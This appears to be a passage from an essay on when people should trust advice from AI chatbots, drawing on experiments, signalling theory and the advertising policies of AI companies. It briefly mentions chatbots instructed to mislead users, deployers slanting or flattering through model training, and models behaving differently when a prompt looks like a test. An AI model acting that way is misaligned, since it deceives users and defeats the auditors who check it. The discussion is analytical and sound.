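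### After an algorithm makes a mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In most of its five studies, participants used admissions data to predict how well business school students would do. They chose whether to earn money from their own predictions or a statistical model's, and the choice applied to all the paid rounds. In another version, they chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's practice predictions and the correct answers.

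People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study and 83% of those who saw both perform had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it more consistently than seeing a human's larger errors lowered their confidence in the human.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In one study, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Those who had seen none of the model's predictions expected it to get 61% of the ranks exactly right, but it got 12% right. Later experiments suggest that obvious blunders cause much of the distrust, and that people avoid a person who makes the same blunder in much the same way.

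Dietvorst and colleagues measured a single choice made soon after the errors, so their studies can't show how long the avoidance lasts. In Han and Ko's second experiment, 294 people received fund advice in three rounds, and for two-thirds of them the second recommendation lost money. Their trust fell sharply, but by the third round it had recovered to 4.73 out of 7 among those who received no explanation for the error (4.55 at the start) and 4.75 among those who received one (4.50 at the start).

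This recovery may overstate how forgiving people are. The session took about 20 minutes, the money was imaginary, and participants received a third recommendation whether they wanted it or not. Someone who stops using a real adviser after a bad recommendation won't see later good advice that might have changed her mind.

### What ignoring sound financial advice costs

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, a participant could expect to earn $1.38 by relying on her own predictions and $1.78 by relying on the model's. In the larger of the two airline studies, the average earnings were 30 cents and 49 cents. Few financial decisions have a clear right answer, so the cost of ignoring real advice is harder to measure.

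In the fund experiment, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested half or all of the income available about 2% of the investment's final value. Ignoring a chatbot that promoted the better fund would have made people about 23 percentage points less likely to choose that fund. The average loss would therefore have been about 0.5%, though a yearly fee on a long investment would cost far more.

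Distrusting good advice can cost people money faster when they are in debt. Suppose a man who needs no emergency fund owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and has $5,000 in savings earning 3%. A chatbot tells him to pay off the card with the savings. If he suspects a trick and ignores the advice, over the year he pays $1,100 in interest and earns $150 on his savings.

Choi and colleagues cite evidence that robo-advice improved diversification and returns relative to risk, with larger gains for people whose investments had been poorly diversified. They also cite research suggesting that the investors who would gain most from advice often don't seek it or act on it. But their own experiment shows why some resistance is sensible. The two AI recommendations led people to take different amounts of risk, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. A cautious person who ignored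 the aggressive recommendation might have lost nothing she valued.

### False alarms

Safety warnings raise a different problem, because the sender often has a reason to warn too much. Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 bank payments, ten of which are scams. It catches nine of the scams but also flags 2% of the honest payments, or about 200, so only about 4% of its alerts are correct. If a customer has seen a dozen alerts, all of them were probably false alarms.

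She may conclude that the next alert is also wrong, and she will usually be right, but ignoring it can still be a mistake. If the average scam would cost her $1,000, a 4% chance of one means an expected loss of about $40, which easily justifies two minutes of checking. If the payment is for $10, the expected loss is 40 cents and checking may not be worth her time.

A bank can reduce false alarms by issuing alerts only when it is more certain, but it will then miss more scams unless its system also gets better at telling scams from honest payments. Readers face the same trade-off when deciding how suspicious to be of persuasive text. The bank may also weigh the two errors differently from its customers, because a missed scam can bring a complaint or a claim for compensation, while a needless alert does the bank almost no harm.

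The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. This fits the idea that people had learned to take warnings less seriously, though comparing areas can't show what people were thinking.

People may ignore a warning because they distrust it or because they have become habituated to it, meaning that they respond less after seeing it repeatedly. Someone who distrusts an alert notices it and doubts it, while someone habituated to it may click it away without taking it in, even if every alert so far has been correct. Brain-imaging research by Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that people's response to a computer security warning drops with repeated exposure, but drops less if the warning's appearance keeps changing. A new design gives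 people no new reason to believe a warning, so the smaller drop points to habituation rather than distrust.

Habituation and distrust need different remedies. A brighter colour may get a habituated user's attention, but it could make a distrustful user feel that the bank is shouting at her. Reducing false alarms should help with both problems, because people see fewer alerts and more of them are correct.

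### When ignoring good advice is rational

People can also believe safety advice and still reasonably ignore it. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that users who reject computer security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows the advice spends time and effort on it, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Suppose a security routine takes one minute a day, or about six hours a year. For a user who values her time at $15 an hour, that costs about $90. If one user in a hundred would otherwise lose $500 each year, and the routine prevents every loss, it saves the average user $5. She would be better off ignoring the advice, even though it is true and well meant.

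The calculation changes for someone with more to lose, such as a bookkeeper who controls a company's accounts. It also leaves out harm to others, since criminals can use a hacked account to deceive its owner's friends. Still, Herley's argument shows why low compliance with safety advice is weak evidence of suspicion. Similarly, if a chatbot recommends a doctor for every ache, a user may skip the appointment because she has learned how much time and money following all such advice would take, without thinking that the chatbot is trying to manipulate her.

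### Safety messages from chatbots

A chatbot's safety message can look like the company protecting itself. Suppose a man writes that he is worn out and can't see the point of his job, and the chatbot replies with a crisis line number. He may read this as concern for him, or as the company trying to avoid blame. The second reading becomes more plausible if he has seen the same number after several harmless complaints.

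If a chatbot gives a helpline number to everyone who mentions feeling low, a user learns almost nothing about himself from receiving it, just as he would learn little from a clinic that recommends the same scan to every customer. But the number still works, whatever the chatbot company's motives are.

We can't infer from the financial experiments how people read such messages, because the hidden interest there was in making a sale. A company that wants to avoid blame benefits from caution, which is often in the user's interest too. A useful test would show people the same scam alert or crisis referral with different explanations of why it appeared, then record whether they stopped the payment or made the call. Asking only whether the message seemed sincere would miss people who resent it but act on it anyway.

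This kind of doubt is more dangerous with emergency advice, because delay can be fatal. Someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance even if she suspects that a chatbot is recommending it only to protect its maker from blame. That motive may explain why the chatbot sends too many people to hospital, but she can't infer from it that she could safely stay at home.

### How health, money and safety differ

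The table gives typical cases, and individual decisions can differ widely.

| Advice | When the user finds out whether it was right | Possible loss from ignoring it when it is sound | Interest that could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor about a changing mole | Days to weeks if she goes, perhaps months if she doesn't | Her life | A clinic gains from more visits, an insurer from fewer |
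| Choose the cheaper fund | Years later, if ever, because market movements hide the effect of fees | A large share of her savings, lost gradually | Commissions and fees |
| Stop a payment that may be a scam | Often within days if she pays, perhaps never if she stops | The whole payment | The bank wants to avoid complaints and claims |
| Call an ambulance or a crisis line | Minutes to days | A life | The company wants to avoid blame |

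Feedback is slowest in finance, so a dishonest adviser can keep customers for years and an honest one can't easily prove its worth. Feedback on scam alerts can be quick but misleading. A customer who ignores a false alarm soon learns that nothing bad happened, but when she heeds a true one and cancels the payment, she may never learn that it saved her money. She can therefore come to distrust an alert system that is worth heeding.

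A customer should also consider which advice benefits the adviser. A seller gains when she buys, so she should doubt "buy this fund" more than "this fund is too expensive for you". A company that fears blame is more likely to exaggerate a danger than to play it down, so its reassurance may deserve more weight than its routine warnings. She should still check a payment after a routine warning if checking takes two minutes and missing a scam would mean losing her savings.

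## Can an adviser show its honesty in what it says?

An honest chatbot could tell a saver, "Nobody pays me if you buy this fund." If that sentence made people more willing to follow its advice, a dishonest deployer would instruct its own chatbot to say the same. Savers would then see the sentence with both good and bad advice, and it would help them tell the two apart no better than fluency does. Any wording that makes an honest adviser more credible has this problem, unless a dishonest one would find it hard to use.

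### How much cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In the model, the report can convey more when the two want more similar things.

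Suppose a laptop is either fragile, and an extended warranty is worth buying, or sturdy, and the warranty is a waste. The shop's chatbot has the repair records, while the customer thinks the two are equally likely. The shop earns $30 on every warranty. If selling a needless one would cost it $50 in future business, the shop does best by telling the truth in both cases, and the customer can believe what she reads. If a needless warranty would cost it only $10, the shop does best by recommending the warranty every time. A customer who knows this learns nothing from the recommendation, even though it is worded the same as an honest one.

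When there are more than two possible states, a user can believe some of what an adviser says even if its interests differ slightly from hers. Suppose a problem's urgency can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the adviser wants the user to act as if it were 10 points higher than it is. She can trust a report of "below 30" or "above 30", but not an exact figure, because the adviser would add 10 to it. After either report, she will act on the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. If the true value is 30, the adviser wants her to act on 40, which is equally far from both. If the true value is lower, it prefers that she act on 15, and if it is higher, on 65, so it has no reason to lie about the range. If the adviser wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, she could trust it to distinguish three ranges. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, she could believe nothing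 it reported.

In this model the receiver knows how far the sender's interests differ from her own. A chatbot user often doesn't.

### Job applications before and after AI writing tools

Writing used to carry some information because it took effort. An employer who received a letter about her project could tell that the applicant had at least read the description. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this evidence on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model score a large sample of the applications from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each addressed the details of the job.

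Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, raising an application's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. The same worker wrote more tailored applications when she spent longer on them, and hired workers whose applications were more tailored were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The link between tailoring and finishing with that rating shrank by about 41% when Galdin and Silbert controlled for the time workers had spent on their applications, which suggests that tailoring mattered largely because it revealed effort. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on each application.

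In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that writes an application with one click. Applications written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for applications before ChatGPT. Among applications written with the tool, those that workers spent more time on were less tailored. In the 2024 data, tailoring no longer predicted five-star work, and a one-standard-deviation increase was worth only $14.85. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the application.

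Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. That is an extreme case, since real employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. But it shows that able workers lose out when a signal stops working, and honest advisers are in the same position.

The comparison with advice has a limit, because a tailored letter was evidence of ability and effort, not of honesty. Swindlers have always written attentive letters to people with enough money to justify the effort. Now they can easily write one to everybody, so a reply that carefully addresses each of a user's worries is no longer evidence that anyone has spent time on her case.

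### Admitting drawbacks

A two-sided message gives the case against a recommendation as well as the case for it. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this kind of openness on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). Telling people about a vaccine's negative features made them less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

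*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive texts with balanced ones that also described risks, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. In an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, unvaccinated British adults trusted a balanced text about as much as a persuasive one adapted from the National Health Service's website (5.39 and 5.28 out of 7), and were equally willing to be vaccinated whichever they read. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, and it made them less angry. In a second experiment, on nuclear power, readers found the balanced text more trustworthy, but the persuasive text won more support for nuclear power.

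Balance can therefore make people trust an adviser more but agree with it less. A deceiver who wants only a quick sale has less reason to imitate balance than one who needs the customer to come back. But these experiments didn't mix sound and misleading advice, so they can't show whether balance helps people tell the two apart.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did test that in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 people difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for correctly judging which ones. The last column of the table gives discernment (d′), calculated from the two percentages.

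| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |

People who saw the two-sided explanation and people who saw the full reasoning both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanation did make people stricter about accepting answers, which is an advantage when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than accepting a right one does good. But with 25 people in each group, the seven-point drop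 in wrong answers they accepted could easily be due to chance.

A dishonest adviser can also choose which drawbacks to admit. The skin clinic's chatbot could warn the woman with the changing mole that a scan takes half an hour and leave out that her own doctor could examine the mole for less. In the book experiment, the chatbots gave plenty of caveats, but attached them to the books they were not promoting. An admission is better evidence of honesty if it would put the customer off buying, because a dishonest seller would least want to make that kind of admission.

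### Saying how sure it is

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a language model's wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Both phrases express the same doubt, so readers seem to have reacted partly to the wording.

Their own experiment replaced phrases with numbers. The 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI model that was wrong on four. One group saw no measure of the AI's uncertainty. The other groups saw a figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word.

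| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate, and the gap between agreement with right and wrong answers did not differ reliably between groups. The word-by-word shading increased agreement overall, even though it was meant to show doubt. The displays did not significantly change people's confidence in the AI's answers, but two of them lowered people's confidence in their own.

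Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the confidence figures were part of the problem, because language models tend to be overconfident. A label of "90% sure" is useful only if about nine in ten of the answers with that label are right. A user can't check this from one answer, and a dishonest deployer can have its chatbot display any figure.

General warnings have a similar weakness. In an experiment on health questions, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about the risks of language models lowered every kind of trust it measured, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers.

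Admitting to weak evidence can also put an honest adviser at a disadvantage. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed Americans a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. Those who read that the evidence was low quality trusted it less than those who read nothing about its quality, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Poor evidence deserves less trust, but this means that an adviser gains trust by not disclosing that its evidence is poor.

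A cautious tone is no more reliable a sign of honesty than a confident one, because doubt can be false too. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that vaccines might be linked to autism, although a large body of research has disproved this, as CIDRAP's *Words matter* points out. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) compared the new wording with the old. People who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated, according to the magazine Nautilus. They also trusted the CDC less, according to LISAvienna, a life-science network in Vienna.

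### Citing sources

A list of sources can reassure people even if they never check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they had chosen whether to check, so some may have checked because they already had doubts.

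Real sources can help people who use them. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which sources made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim.

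A chatbot can produce a list of references in a few seconds, whether or not the references are any good. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust text with references even if the sources are irrelevant or don't exist. Few would find out, because people usually don't open the references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how often people hovered over or clicked on references in several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People were still highly satisfied, even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

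### Plain explanations

If readers have learned to distrust sales talk, an honest adviser could try avoiding it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much style matters. They asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

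People followed the AI significantly more often when its prediction came with the neutral explanation than when it came alone. The extremely persuasive explanation seemed to have less effect, and people took longer to decide after reading it. Perhaps its exaggerated language put them on guard, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict, but Marusich and colleagues did not test this.

No style made people's decisions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, leaving people less able to tell them apart than when they saw only the prediction. Plain prose may arouse less suspicion than a hard sell, but that gives deceivers a reason to use it too.

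### Claims that people can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses, so the speaker can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Suppose a chatbot tells a saver that one fund charges 0.2% a year and another 1.2%. She can look up both figures in a couple of minutes. An honest adviser loses nothing by giving these figures, and she can easily catch one that misstates them on purpose.

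A check on an adviser's claims has to be easy and has to settle the question. Villavicencio and colleagues put links and a search panel next to an AI's answers to questions deliberately chosen to be hard to answer with a search engine. Participants who saw no uncertainty figures clicked on links 56% of the time, far more often than people seem to in ordinary use, yet got only about 66% of the questions right. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of them wrong. An honest adviser would therefore help more by pointing to the one fact the decision depends on than by supplying a dozen links.

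People can treat other signals as a substitute for checking. When participants saw an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, they clicked on links only 32% of the time and searched the web less. Some may have felt that the figures made checking unnecessary.

A user can also test an adviser by checking predictions that soon prove true or false. Suppose a man gets a call from someone claiming to work for his bank. A chatbot tells him that the call is probably a scam, and that the caller will object if he offers to hang up and ring the number on his bank card. He can make the offer and see within a minute whether the caller objects.

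A series of such predictions gives an adviser a record. Suppose a good adviser's predictions come true 90% of the time and a bluffer's 50%. Someone who at first thinks she is equally likely to have either should be about 85% sure she has the good one after three correct predictions. If the first prediction fails, she should be only about 17% sure. The predictions have to be risky, since anyone can foresee that a patient may feel nervous before an appointment.

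Even a good record is better evidence of competence than of motives. The skin clinic's chatbot could predict the waiting time to the minute and still sell the woman a scan she doesn't need. A swindler can also give sound advice on small matters until the customer trusts him with a large one. Some of an honest adviser's predictions will fail too, and people may then stop using it, as they did with the algorithm in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. Quick feedback doesn't always teach people when to trust an adviser either. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each of their 20 decisions whether it had been right, and the explanations still didn't improve their accuracy.

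The larger difficulty is that most people don't check. This matters less if many people receive the same claim. If a company prints a false fee in a leaflet for 10,000 customers and 1% of them look it up, a hundred people will discover the lie, and one of them may tell the rest. But a chatbot can write something different for each customer, so only that customer can catch a false claim. If she opens one source in eight, she has a seven-in-eight chance of missing an invented one.

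## Can anything outside the conversation vouch for an adviser?

Most people don't check what a chatbot tells them, but they may know something about the company behind it, such as how it earns its money or whether anyone has examined the chatbot's advice. This evidence helps only if a dishonest company would find it hard to produce.

### Signals that cost a deceiver more

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a dishonest adviser would lose too much by copying it. Michael Spence (1973) worked out the idea for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't see which is which. Applicants can get education, which is assumed to teach them nothing useful. Each unit of education costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger ones half as much.

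Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Those 1.5 units would cost a weaker applicant 1.5, which is more than the extra 1 she would earn, so she doesn't get them. They cost a stronger applicant only 0.75, so he does. Employers can then use education to tell the two apart. If they required only half a unit, everybody would get it, and employers couldn't use it to distinguish between applicants.

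A signal can show that an adviser is honest if a deceiver would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted, while an honest adviser would lose less than it would gain. Giving up advertising could be such a signal. Suppose an honest company would only place labelled advertisements beside its chatbot's answers, while a dishonest one would also let advertisers pay to change the answers. The figures in the table are invented.

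| Per user, per year | Honest company | Dishonest company |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising income it would give up | $10 | $50 |
| Extra subscription income if users trust it | $30 | $30 |
| Result of giving up advertising | +$20 | −$20 |

Only the honest company gains by giving up advertising, so users can trust a chatbot that carries none. But suppose paid-for answers added just $10 per user to the $10 from labelled advertisements. The dishonest company would then give up $20 to gain $30, so it would drop advertising too, and users could no longer identify the honest company by its lack of advertising. Users can also wrongly take advertising as a sign of dishonesty, since an honest company whose users can't afford subscriptions may need advertisements to stay open.

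The dishonest company also has to actually lose the money. If it can announce that it has no advertisers and take commissions in secret, the announcement is not evidence of honesty. It may also profit from a temporary sacrifice. Suppose it gives up advertising for one year, then brings it back, and users keep trusting it for another year. It earns $30 per user in the first year and $80 in the second, for a total of $110, compared with $100 if it had carried advertisements throughout. If its contract made it pay each user $20 for breaking the promise, it would earn only $90 per user and would have done better to keep the advertisements.

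Giving up advertising can protect users even if it reveals nothing about the company's character, because it removes one reason for the company to slant its answers.

### What AI companies promised about advertising in 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and said that they would not influence the answers. It launched them in February for users of the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, noticed that the company had kept the freedom to change the programme later, for example by adding new kinds of advertisement and new ways for businesses to buy them.

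OpenAI has used that freedom. The first advertisements were sponsored links with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. By October, the company was introducing a more visual format and new tools for measuring how well advertisements work (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). In January it had said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisements, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), which counts four changes to the rules since March. This does not necessarily break the January promise, since a health product can appear beside a conversation about something else, but it shows how quickly the rules change.

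Some terms have changed in users' favour. In February, OpenAI said it matched advertisements to users' past and current chats. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI used only the current chat.

For advice, the most important promise is that advertisers can't affect the answers. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system in which a language model interprets the conversation and ads are chosen by auction. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), this system runs separately from the one that writes the replies. If so, the reply shouldn't depend on who wins the auction. But users have to take the company's word for the separation, and it wouldn't stop a company from training its model in ways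 that suit advertisers.

Anthropic went further in February, when it said that Claude would stay free of advertising and that it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising income and no sign of plans for any in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. The $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026 came from subscriptions and from charging customers to use its models.

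This refusal is weaker as a costly signal than it looks. OpenAI's advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year at the end of August, and ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so the income is roughly 83 cents per user a year. That figure could rise a lot, because the business is new and many users see no advertisements. But a company with Anthropic's other income can currently do without such a sum whether or not it is honest. A better argument for the refusal is that it removes one motive, though others remain. A company that charges for use gains when people come back, and flattery may bring them back. The refusal also doesn't bind a skin clinic that builds its own chatbot on Claude.

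Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that Anthropic's stock market listing and large financial commitments could test its rejection of advertising. Rijo also points out that Google and Amazon, two of the world's largest sellers of advertising, own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models.

Google has promised the least about its chatbot, Gemini. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google's head of advertising said in December 2025 that there were no current plans for ads in Gemini, but by April another executive was open to the idea. The company has since advertised for an engineering director to build them. The job listing describes combining clues from several messages to tell when a user might want to buy something, and says paid content should be clearly distinguishable. After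 journalists at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the job, Google replaced "Ads" in its title with "Monetization" but left the duties unchanged, as Dergarabedian (2026) also reports in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*.

MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026) recalls that Google promised in 2017 that the contents of Gmail "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization". In October 2026, nine years later, Google narrowed that promise by adding a few words to its privacy policy, making an exception for people who choose to share that data with other Google services. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, explains that information from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can now shape the advertisements in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google's search.

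Any of these companies could change its policy by publishing a new one. The main penalty would be embarrassment, which is greatest for Anthropic because it has made the plainest promise. Courts can add a further penalty if a promise is specific enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* that an American judge let customers pursue key claims over Anthropic's offer of "5x or 20x more usage" on an expensive plan, but dismissed others. In what appears to be the same case, Anthropic argued that it had "never promised" fixed rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Lawyers could argue far longer over a promise to put users first, because it is vaguer than a number. A promise such as "We will refund your subscription if we introduce advertisements" would be easier to enforce.

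### What people learn from an adviser's record

Users may not care how a company earns its money if its advice keeps turning out to be right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's record. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time in the first four conversations, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much that record mattered.

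The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test. In the fifth round, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some students had been told the correct answer after each round, while others had received no feedback. Some had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the chatbot's answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

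| The chatbot's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied much less on the chatbot that had misled them. Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four still talked almost half of the students out of something they knew. The record made no reliable difference for these students, as the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance.

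It is at least as worrying that 67% of these students, who had good reason to trust the chatbot, made a mistake by following its advice. Feedback had taught them about the chatbot but hadn't helped them judge its argument. A swindler could exploit this by first giving sound advice on small matters.

People were easier to persuade on questions they were unsure about, even when they had feedback. In the final round of the first experiment, which used such questions, the chatbot persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when people were 90% sure of their own view, but only about one point when they were 50% sure. People usually ask a chatbot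 about things they don't know, which is when they are least protected from false answers.

Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, participants who at first disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer 83% of the time in the opening conversation, before it had any record. After four correct answers, they switched 90% of the time, a rise that could be due to chance. A comparison that better accounts for how often the chatbot was right suggests a larger rise, from 74% to 90%. After a mixed record, they switched only 55% of the time. People trusted the chatbot at first and became warier only after seeing it fail, which is the opposite of blanket suspicion.

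Even then, students couldn't tell what kind of failure they had seen. Those who used the always-wrong chatbot and received feedback rated honest errors and instructions to mislead them as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). Some also noticed errors without acting on them. In the second experiment, students judged that the always-right chatbot had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but they followed both equally.

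Participants earned nothing for correct answers and finished in one sitting, so people with money or health at stake might learn faster. But they would rarely get such good feedback. The woman with the changing mole, for example, doesn't find out a minute after the chat whether the advice was right.

An outside examiner can collect the feedback that a single user lacks. Suppose one in 20 of a chatbot's answers is misleading. A user who checks ten answers has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. An examiner who checks a thousand should find about 50 misleading answers, and can publish the result for everyone who uses the chatbot.

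### Audits, marks and published instructions

A deployer can submit to such an examination, display a mark indicating that it has passed one, or publish the instructions it gives its chatbot, but a dishonest deployer can get around each of these.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Who checks it | How a deployer could fake or evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | How the chatbot answered many questions at a particular time | An auditor or outside researchers | Hire a lenient auditor, or change the chatbot afterwards |
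| Certification mark | That the deployer met a standard | The body that issues the mark | Copy the logo, or choose an undemanding standard |
| Published instructions | What the deployer told the model to do | Anyone who reads them | Use a different version, or train the aim into the model |

How well an outside auditor can vouch for an adviser depends heavily on who pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported illegal readings as legal. For some factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a common fund and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, and the factories then polluted less.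 An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor gives that auditor the same incentive to report favorably.

A law that requires audits may not produce many. New York City makes employers publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers had a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covered their tools, so a missing report did not prove that an employer had broken it.

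Outsiders can sometimes study a system without being its official auditor. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) analysed on a large scale who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. A similar study could test whether advertisers affect the answers. Researchers might put 2,000 shopping questions to a plan with advertisements and to one without, then count how many answers recommend advertisers' products. If the share were 7% on the plan with advertisements and 5% on the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but it might arise because the plans run on different models. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so good audit results don't guarantee the same conduct with ordinary users.

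A certification label lets users see the result of an audit at a glance. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. But they did not test whether people could tell a deserved label from an undeserved one.

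Website seals give reason to worry about that. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. In Spence's terms, it cost a deceiver less than the trust was worth. A seal from a stricter competitor had some value. In 2014, TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had skipped more than a thousand of the yearly checks it claimed to make.

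A certification mark can also be valid without showing that an adviser's answers are honest. For example, certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, confirms that an organisation has procedures for handling AI risks.

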